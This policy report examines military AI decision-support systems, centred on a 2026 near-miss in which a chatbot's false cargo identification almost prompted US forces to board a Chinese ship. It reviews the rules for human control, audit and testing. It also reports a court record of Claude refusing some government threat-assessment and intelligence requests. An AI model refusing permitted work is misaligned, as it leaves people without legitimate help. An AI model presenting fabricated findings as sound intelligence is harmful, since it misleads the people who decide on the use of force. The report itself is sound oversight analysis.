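# Human control, audit, testing and crisis communication as requirements for military AI

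## AI decision support and the path from a false report to a military decision

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a military decision that a person formally makes. Armed forces use such systems with artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, assess threats, propose targets and draft plans. False or weak information can pass through these systems and come out looking like a sound basis for using force. Four requirements are meant to make the systems acceptable despite this risk: people must be able to control them, independent reviewers must be able to audit them, testers must gather evidence of how they behave, and adversaries must be able to reach each other in a crisis.

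### What the systems do

Some of this software fuses sensor data, matching a radar track, a satellite image and an intercepted call to one object on one map so that an officer need not compare three screens. Other software summarises intelligence. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* gives two American examples. One is a National Security Agency programme that identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages. The other is OSIRIS, a CIA platform on which a language model (a program trained on text that writes answers to users' prompts) condenses public material for analysts, who can then question it through a chatbot. A third kind of software nominates targets by marking objects in imagery that resemble, say, a missile launcher and passing them on for approval. Systems can also propose courses of action by drafting options for a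 commander, with the forces and weapons each would need.

Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, does several of these jobs at once. According to a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, it began with computer vision software that classifies objects in drone footage and grew into a tool for targeting in the field. By the 2026 war with Iran, it also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios. The speaker in an NPR interview said there were more than 160 intelligence feeds and that the model could help with every part of approving a target except the approval itself. The interview deserves some caution because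 it comes from a third-party copy in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*.

Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. It produces a map, a list or a paragraph that a person must then act on, whereas an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, relied on this distinction when he said that AI sifts data in seconds but a human always decides what to strike and when. The distinction also mattered in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, and the government briefly banned it. The military kept using Claude for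 target identification in Iran anyway, which shows that even a firm refusal to support autonomous weapons places almost no limit on decision support.

The protection a human decision gives depends on what the person knows and how long they have to decide. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event said there were more than 13,000 AI-assisted strikes in Iran in about 38 days. That is roughly 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The figure is unofficial and doesn't show how much AI contributed to any one strike, and many staffs work in parallel. Still, the rate lends some support to the concern in Defense One (2026) that the push for faster deployment could overwhelm planners' ability to validate their data.

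### Noise, misjudgment and escalation

Informational noise is false, stale, duplicated or ambiguous information that looks like a signal. AI fabrication is only one source of it. In late February 2026, an American missile struck a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that an analyst's note had gone unread and that the relevant systems did not exchange data. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites sources who blamed people rather than the AI. In both accounts, the noise was old information that still looked current.

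Strategic misjudgment is a state's wrong belief about an adversary's acts or intentions that shapes a decision about force or readiness. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. Noise does not always lead to misjudgment, because most bad reports go no further than the staff who receive them. A misjudgment may not lead to escalation if nobody acts on it or the other side does not respond.

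### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which described a false intelligence report that nearly led to a military decision. The report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was transporting components of a nuclear weapons program.

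Ynet, an Israeli news site, gives the fullest English retelling of the report's origin. An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, the list of goods on board, from Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. The analyst gave it to a chatbot, which combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and misidentified the cargo. Engineers call this kind of error a hallucination, meaning false output that reads as fluently as true output. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

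Commanders took the report for ordinary intelligence and began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material, so they called off the boarding.

Some parts of this story have more sources than others. UDN's *AI誤判中國船載核武計畫零件！美軍一度要攔截*, from a Taiwanese news site, gives the most exact count of CNN's sources. Four people described the move to intercept. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Most of the retellings repeat the phrase "entirely false", which comes from one person. One source also told CNN that similar hallucinations had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, but the retellings give no second example.

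The whole account comes from CNN, which relied on unnamed sources. Later articles repeat CNN's reporting without adding sources of their own, so they do not corroborate it. A few add details. Global Times' *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026) says the ship was carrying the parts to Iran, but AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN did not specify where the vessel was bound. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the vessel continued on its commercial voyage, which is plausible but appears in no other retelling.

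### What nobody outside has established

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The single source's verdict on the report rules out the nuclear components but does not show that the cargo was otherwise innocent.

It is also not known which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. The distinction may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official told CNN that internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The retellings also disagree on how the chatbot got the intelligence. Ynet reports that it drew on signals intelligence stored in government databases, while The Indian Express reports that the analyst fed it the classified material by hand. If the first account is right, the chatbot was almost certainly a tool the government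 had installed, but under the second it could have been any chatbot.

The largest gap in the public record is how the error was discovered. Most accounts credit "officials", and only The Indian Express mentions more experienced analysts. No account explains what prompted the second look. It may have been a routine check made before every boarding, in which case an existing safeguard worked, though very late, or somebody may have happened to have a doubt, in which case the military was lucky. The lessons of the case depend on which it was.

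None of the coverage contains an official confirmation or denial. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately reply to AFP. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate both the aborted interception and the school strike, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. The senators attribute the faulty intelligence to Special Operations Command Pacific, while press accounts say an analyst at Special Operations Command was working from the Pacific command's material, so it is unclear which office issued it. Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, later cited the near-miss in a letter to President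 Trump about his own use of chatbots and asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November, as FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports. Both letters rely on press reports, so they do not corroborate the story.

The Chinese reaction in this coverage came from analysts, not the government. In Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Shen Yi of Fudan University argued for mechanisms to keep technical failures from growing into security crises. He thought these mechanisms need not involve sharing algorithms or military models.

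Global Times also reported that some Chinese social-media users thought the Americans were blaming AI for an old weakness of their own. They pointed to the false intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and the mistaken bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. The objection has force, because bad intelligence led to military action long before chatbots, and here an analyst accepted an answer without adequate checking. But AI seems to have reduced the labour involved. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." An analyst who wanted to claim that a manifest concealed nuclear components would once have had to assemble the argument and write it up, and might have noticed along the way that it did not hold. In this case, software supplied both the conclusion and the write-up.

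### Six steps from information to reaction

The case has six stages: raw information, machine inference, formatted report, circulation, preparation for action and the adversary's reaction. At each stage, the error takes a different form and requires a different amount of effort to catch.

The raw information (the reporting on the manifest, the signals intelligence and the open-source material) may all have been accurate. But the manifest entry, which nobody has published, was probably somewhat ambiguous from the start, because manifests describe goods in a few commercial words and many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses.

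The AI system inferred from these records that the ship was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons program. The records mentioned certain goods, but none of the sources made that claim. At this point, one analyst could have caught the error by checking the manifest for about an hour.

The next step was the formatted report. Military readers trust the standard format because they assume that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. When AI does the formatting, a report can look that way even if nobody has weighed them. Someone reading a chatbot's answer at least knows where it came from, but a commander reading the finished report apparently did not, because officials discovered the AI's part only on closer examination.

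As the claim circulated, more people believed it, but the evidence for it did not grow. According to The Cipher Brief, an American intelligence analyst may receive machine-generated correlations in seconds but still wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate or for someone to validate the sourcing. Wartime pressure makes it tempting to skip these slower steps. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology adds to the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 aims to give AI tools to some three million military and civilian staff at all classification levels, but officials told CNN that no single standard governs how to verify what the tools produce. Once a report has lost its provenance, meaning the record of where each claim came from and every change made to it, a second office that repeats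 the claim can be mistaken for a second source.

Doubts about a report become harder to act on once preparations for a military operation begin. Planners who must intercept a moving ship have a deadline, and they focus more on whether the boarding will work than on whether the report describes the cargo correctly. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when available evidence shows it is wrong, may add to this, although the people preparing the boarding seem not to have known that a machine was involved. According to two sources, aircraft were already in the air, and by then calling a halt meant reversing an operation under way. Officials did reverse it, so The Maritime Executive describes the loss as a misuse of resources.

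The case ended before the adversary could react. Had the boarding gone ahead, Beijing would have seen armed Americans on a Chinese ship without knowing that a chatbot was involved. It would have had to guess the motive, and deliberate provocation would have been an obvious guess. The American misjudgment would then have led to a Chinese one. Estimates of what would have followed cannot be tested, and they range from a serious diplomatic incident, which The Maritime Executive considers almost certain, to the war that CNN's source had in mind.

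A reaction could also begin before any boarding, since preparations are visible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on Jing'an, a Chinese firm that claims to have located more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft in a few days by cross-checking ship and flight data. American officials doubt that such firms can penetrate stealth communications, but they find the trend worrying. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants decision-support systems of its own. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of the PLA's published requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found it seeking AI for command, intelligence and targeting, among other functions. These requests show what the PLA wants, which may differ considerably from what it fields. If such systems enter service, one side's mistaken sortie becomes input for the other side's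 software, and the six steps start again. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* likewise warns that AI in ordinary sensors and intelligence tools may give leaders false confidence in their picture of events when they make nuclear decisions.

### Where the four requirements come in

Each requirement addresses a different part of this path, but it is harder to say whether they would have stopped the ship operation any earlier.

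- Human control works between the finished report and the preparation for action, where a person with enough time, access to the sources and authority can question the recommendation or refuse it.
- Audit works on the report and its circulation, where records that show a chatbot identified the cargo allow a reader to go back to the manifest.
- Testing works on the machine inference, ideally before anyone relies on the system, by measuring how often it gets such identifications wrong and under what conditions.
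- Crisis communication works on the adversary's reaction, by giving two governments an authenticated way to explain or query a military move before either answers it with force.

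## Finding which rules bind a decision-support system

No single law governs military decision-support systems, so the rules that apply to one depend on who supplies it and whether it is part of a weapon, informs the use of force, or is connected to nuclear command. The rules also vary in strength. A statute binds the Pentagon until Congress changes it, and a treaty binds the states that have joined it. A presidential memorandum or a department directive binds officials until someone with the same authority withdraws it. The effect of a policy memo or an international declaration depends mostly on how far its readers choose to follow it.

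### Is the software part of a weapon?

The strictest American text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the whole department (since renamed the Department of War) and covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

For these weapons, the directive contains three of the four requirements but has no provision for communicating with an adversary. Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and again after changes. Lawyers must review it too. Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding,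 unless it belongs to one of a few exempt categories, such as ship and base defences against incoming attack. The Deputy Secretary can waive these approvals in cases of urgent military need.

The directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so a reviewer first has to establish whether the software is part of one. If a program that recognises tanks in images runs in an armoured vehicle's sights and marks tanks for the gunner, the directive probably covers it, because a weapon that cues potential targets to its operator counts as semi-autonomous. If the same program runs at a headquarters and gives staff a list of tanks, the directive probably does not cover it, even though the program could make the same mistakes there.

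Newer products make the boundary harder to draw. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. The article says it is unclear where such systems would fall under the directive.

Even when a system is part of a weapon, the central requirement is vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 directive nor its 2023 replacement explains what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides. The vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. That is reasonable for weapons as different as a missile interceptor and a loitering drone,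 but without criteria for each weapon, a reviewer can hardly ever show that a design fails the requirement.

The 2023 text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September with no public report of a new version, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check that it is still current.

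Many states are also bound by Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires them to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain and China are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own directives require legal reviews of weapons. "Means or method" is broader than "weapon", and a state could read it to include software that shapes targeting, but the article does not settle whether a state must. The review establishes only whether a state may lawfully use something, so a targeting tool could pass it and still be wrong too often to trust.

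### Does it inform the use of force?

Few binding rules written for AI apply to software outside the weapon itself. The law of war still requires the people who decide on a strike to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, but it does not specify how to build, test or document the software they consult.

The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles of 2020 call for AI that is traceable, reliable and governable, among other things, and a 2021 memo added six tenets of "responsible AI". These apply only loosely to decision-support systems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review published on 14 October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for processing surveillance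 and improving tactical decisions. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and not a department instruction.

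Ten officials answering for their own projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The staffing figure is easier to interpret. By February, the division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

NSPM-11 carries more weight because agencies must follow it. It covers AI across the national security agencies, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. The memorandum requires testing and holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy. It also requires AI to be controllable, but defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That is weaker than human control, meaning a person's practical ability to understand, question, change or stop what a system recommends. An agency could monitor a targeting tool's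 results each month and correct the tool, even if the officer approving each target had no way to question any of them.

More detailed rules may exist or be in preparation. The memorandum ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex within 90 days, and standard testing methods within 120 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that it also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and the guidance associated with it. That guidance had set minimum practices, including testing and steps against automation bias, for AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions that carried significant national security risks. A chatbot that identifies a ship's cargo as nuclear components would arguably have been covered.

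Targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to strike, is changing too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on an unpublished revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine envisions moving from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both may be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing current practice. A reviewer should still ask whether a given system was built to keep a human in the loop for those decisions or to initiate actions itself while a human monitors it.

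Congress has so far passed only limited legislation on military AI. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 told the Pentagon to form a team that will write a common framework for assessing AI models, which is more relevant to a chatbot than any rule about weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would go much further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require systems to let human operators supervise, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also set testing criteria and create a repository of failures and near misses. But the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its provisions may also change or disappear, as those in committee drafts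 often do. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* indicates that the act was not yet final in early October.

The British Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), has a wider scope. It applies to AI throughout British defence, so it covers an intelligence tool whether or not the tool counts as a weapon. It requires teams to assess and document ethical risks, makes named senior officers responsible, and requires more senior approval for the riskiest projects. It is an internal directive, not a law, so its legal standing is about the same as that of Directive 3000.09.

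The alliance and international texts also cover decision-support systems, but none is legally binding. NATO's six principles of responsible use, from 2021, include traceability, reliability and governability, with testing throughout a system's life. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, an American initiative, calls for auditable methods, rigorous testing, and training that reduces automation bias. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia.

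Support for such declarations has shrunk. At the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul, about sixty states, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint for action. At the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 attending states signed the closing text. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The text affirms human responsibility and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing.

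The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution affirms that international law applies to AI throughout its life cycle. A second resolution a year later arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so a procurement officer could borrow wording from any of these texts but could not reject a product for violating one unless a national rule or contract had adopted it.

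### Does it touch nuclear command?

Governments have made more promises about AI and nuclear weapons than about any other military use of AI, but most of these promises cover only the final decision to use the weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. Their statement was the first of its kind by the two countries' leaders, but it defined no terms and set up no means of checking compliance.

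American law is only slightly firmer. In the authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared as US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The declaration has no procedure or penalty attached. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's 2027 draft would go further and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would not bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

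If a decision-support system wrongly reports that missiles are on their way, a human still decides whether to launch, so nobody has broken the Lima statement or the proposed ban, but the human is deciding on false information. The Pentagon came closer to addressing this problem in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The guidance that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 then prohibited removing the human from those actions. NSPM-11 appears to have rescinded that prohibition along with the rest. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though the classified annex may.

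In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It covers both the launch decision and the systems that carry warnings. But the United States and Russia, which hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it.

### Who supplies it?

A decision-support system that the military builds for itself is subject only to the military's internal rules. A commercial system is also subject to its contract, and contracts have become one of the main ways the US government regulates military AI.

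In October 2026 the Pentagon issued standard terms for buying large language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* explains that the terms carry out a Trump order against "woke AI", but parts of them are also relevant to informational noise. Models must put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Vendors may have to supply documentation of the model and a way to report bad outputs, and they have 15 business days to answer a written notice of a possible violation. Buyers can tailor the terms to a purchase's complexity and risk. The accuracy clause addresses hallucination more directly than most weapons policy does. But it binds the vendor, and a vendor's answer three weeks later would have come too late for the officers preparing to board the Chinese ship.

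NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on unapproved changes helps anyone responsible for testing, because a test result applies only to the version tested. The ban on blocking use came after a dispute with one supplier and removes a check that the supplier had tried to keep.

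### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Talks failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk.

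Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. The Pentagon argued that a commander must know that a tool will work when needed. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece on the legal arguments, the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Those are decision-support tasks, well outside the two uses Anthropic had ruled out. If the record is right, the Pentagon could worry about reliability without wanting an autonomous weapon.

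Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company under a law that defines supply-chain risk mainly as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader law, which covers any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a technology's operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion that the case turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently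 a repost of ABC News' report, gives Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissenting view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

Both rulings stood after the September decision. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, while the rest of the government may still buy it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

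Anthropic kept its conditions and lost the Pentagon as a customer, a discouraging result so far for anyone who hoped that companies would supply the limits that governments had not. The Pentagon has other vendors, and Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention its plan to put commercial models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Even if Anthropic had won, this would have done little for decision support, since neither of its conditions dealt with a person acting on a false intelligence report. The Pentagon also has a point that a private company's restrictions can change when its management does, and that the public cannot vote on them. That argues for public rules, which do not yet exist for most decision-support systems.

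### Where the analyst's chatbot falls

The chatbot in the Chinese ship case was not a weapon or part of one, so Directive 3000.09 and its weapons review procedures did not apply. Article 36 would be hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, even for a state bound by it. The chatbot dealt with a nuclear subject but had no role in nuclear command, so the rules for nuclear command did not apply either. That left the 2021 memo, whatever contract the vendor had signed, and ordinary rules about sourcing intelligence, which work only if somebody checks the sources.

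The table compares the main texts. "In part" means that a text addresses the requirement without setting a usable standard.

| Text | Force | Covers an analyst's chatbot? | Human control | Audit | Testing | Crisis channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the Pentagon | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Responsible AI memo (2021) | Guidance | Yes | In part | In part | Yes | No |
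| January 2026 AI strategy | Internal order | Yes | Allows waivers | Allows waivers | Allows waivers | No |
| NSPM-11 (2026), public text | Binds US agencies | Yes | In part | In part | Yes | No |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | Not law | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Binds the UK ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NATO principles (2021) | Political | Yes | In part | In part | In part | No |
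| Political Declaration (2023) | Political | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | No |
| Article 36 (1977) | Treaty | Doubtful | No | No | No | No |
| UN resolution on military AI (2024) | Recommendation | Yes | In part | No | No | No |
| UN resolution on nuclear command (2025) | Recommendation | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| REAIM text (2026) | Political, 35 states | Yes | In part | In part | In part | No |

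None of these texts sets up a crisis channel. Governments have left that to diplomacy, as with the AI-incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026.

The Pentagon already has a workable rule for AI output in software development. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must review it as rigorously as human-written code, a human must approve changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used. No comparable public rule covers AI-written intelligence that may lead armed personnel to board a foreign ship.

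### Few central rules or binding ones

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), prioritizes speed. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that two accompanying memoranda set a wartime pace for AI, data and innovation. Under the strategy, a Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On a plain reading, that would include most of the Pentagon's own AI rules, because few of them are statutes.

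The first argument for this approach is competition. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, holds that the department has historically used too little AI and that speed will decide who wins. NSPM-11 adds that competitors are deploying AI with little regard for human oversight, and China's military is seeking to buy it. A second, practical argument is that central rules age quickly when models change every few months, and the department took more than ten years to replace the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09. Delay can also kill people. The systems involved in the strike on the Iranian school reportedly did not exchange data, and the strategy is meant to remove barriers to data sharing, among others.

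Those who want binding rules can point to the GAO's survey, in which four in ten projects did not include in their requirements guidance that everyone was supposed to follow. They can also point to how easily an executive text can be withdrawn, since NSPM-11 withdrew its predecessor in a single sentence. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argues that the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. A statute would be harder to undo, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

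The case for speed is strongest against slow approvals, such as a review that holds back a useful tool for a year while troops work with something worse, and much weaker against requirements that take a user a few minutes. Marking a report as AI-assisted, naming the model and linking each claim to its source would hardly delay adoption, and the Pentagon's software developers now work under a similar rule. If Congress made such requirements binding law, it could easily write a definition that does not cover the next generation of products, just as chatbots can already fall outside the directive's definition of a weapon system. A short statute that required records and human checks for any AI output used to justify force, and left the technical detail to the department, would avoid much of that problem. Until something like it exists, an official who wants these safeguards for a decision-support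 system will mostly have to write them into the contract or make them a condition of approval.

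## Designing human review that can change the decision

A person's approval counts as control only if that person could realistically have decided otherwise. The commanders preparing to intercept the Chinese ship had the formal power to refuse but apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so they had no particular reason to refuse.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a "human in the loop", someone who must authorise an action before it happens, can have no real influence on the decision. Rules that require such a person often ignore the person's skills and weaknesses, and how working with a machine changes their behaviour. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, also thinks the phrase creates a false sense of security, but she also worries about people interfering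 with machines that work.

Lawmakers still tend to require a human reviewer without setting the conditions that would let that person change the decision. A bipartisan House bill of July 2026, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), would subject any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because these are alternatives, a single click might satisfy the clause. President Trump's June memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would carry it out. One critic told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems."

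Congress heard the same concern on 16 September 2026, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), names decision-support systems and lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough, because the person approving can lack the time and information to judge. The commission also heard that AI had shortened targeting in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Joe Chapa, the ethicist from Massachusetts, spoke about auditing and training. The witnesses were invited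 experts, several of them from advocacy groups, and their testimony does not measure how common the problem is.

### Five conditions for control

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should adopt "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners have used for years. Officials can check for it only once it is defined as conditions that a system either meets or fails. Five seem necessary: access to the underlying evidence, time, competence, authority to refuse, and a working way to stop or reverse the action. Meeting only four may achieve nothing. For example, an experienced analyst with access to the sources and an hour to review them has no control if a colonel overrules her refusal without reading it.

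Access to evidence means the reviewer can open the image, intercept or manifest behind a recommendation, see its date, and compare it with a source the system did not use. Designers therefore have to link each claim to its source, and the organisation has to give reviewers clearance to open those sources. More people then see sensitive intelligence, which agencies have good reasons to resist. If reviewers seldom open the sources, or if their written reasons repeat the system's summary almost word for word, they are not using their access to check the recommendations.

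The House bill would help because it would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. But that source can contain the same mistake. The strike on the Iranian school at Minab reportedly involved outdated information, and a reviewer who compared the target with another copy of the old record would have found no discrepancy.

Reviewers cannot check every kind of output this way. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, points out that an operator can, at least in principle, verify whether a machine has correctly identified an enemy vehicle. A prediction of the enemy's intentions may remain open to dispute even after the event, and a plan that failed may still have been the best one available. Reviewers cannot check a prediction or plan against a photograph, so they need to see its assumptions and at least one rival explanation.

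Time is the easiest condition to measure. An armed force can set a minimum review time or cap the number of recommendations a reviewer receives in a shift. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, proposes a "temporal minimum" that would make fully autonomous engagement an exception. The cap probably matters more, because a minimum does little by itself if a reviewer can just wait until the time has passed. Under a cap, the force must either employ more reviewers or accept fewer recommendations. The condition is not being met if review times shrink whenever volume rises, or if approvals arrive faster than anyone could have opened the source.

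A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the software. Someone checking ship cargoes, for example, should know which industrial parts have civilian uses and which cargoes the software tends to get wrong. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, assign much of this work to "integrators", the project managers, lawyers, interface specialists and engineers who fit a system into an organisation and make sure its users can interpret and question what it displays. One of their cautionary examples comes from the Second World War. The mathematics behind most ciphers is robust, but Japanese operators reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers uncover the plan to attack Midway.

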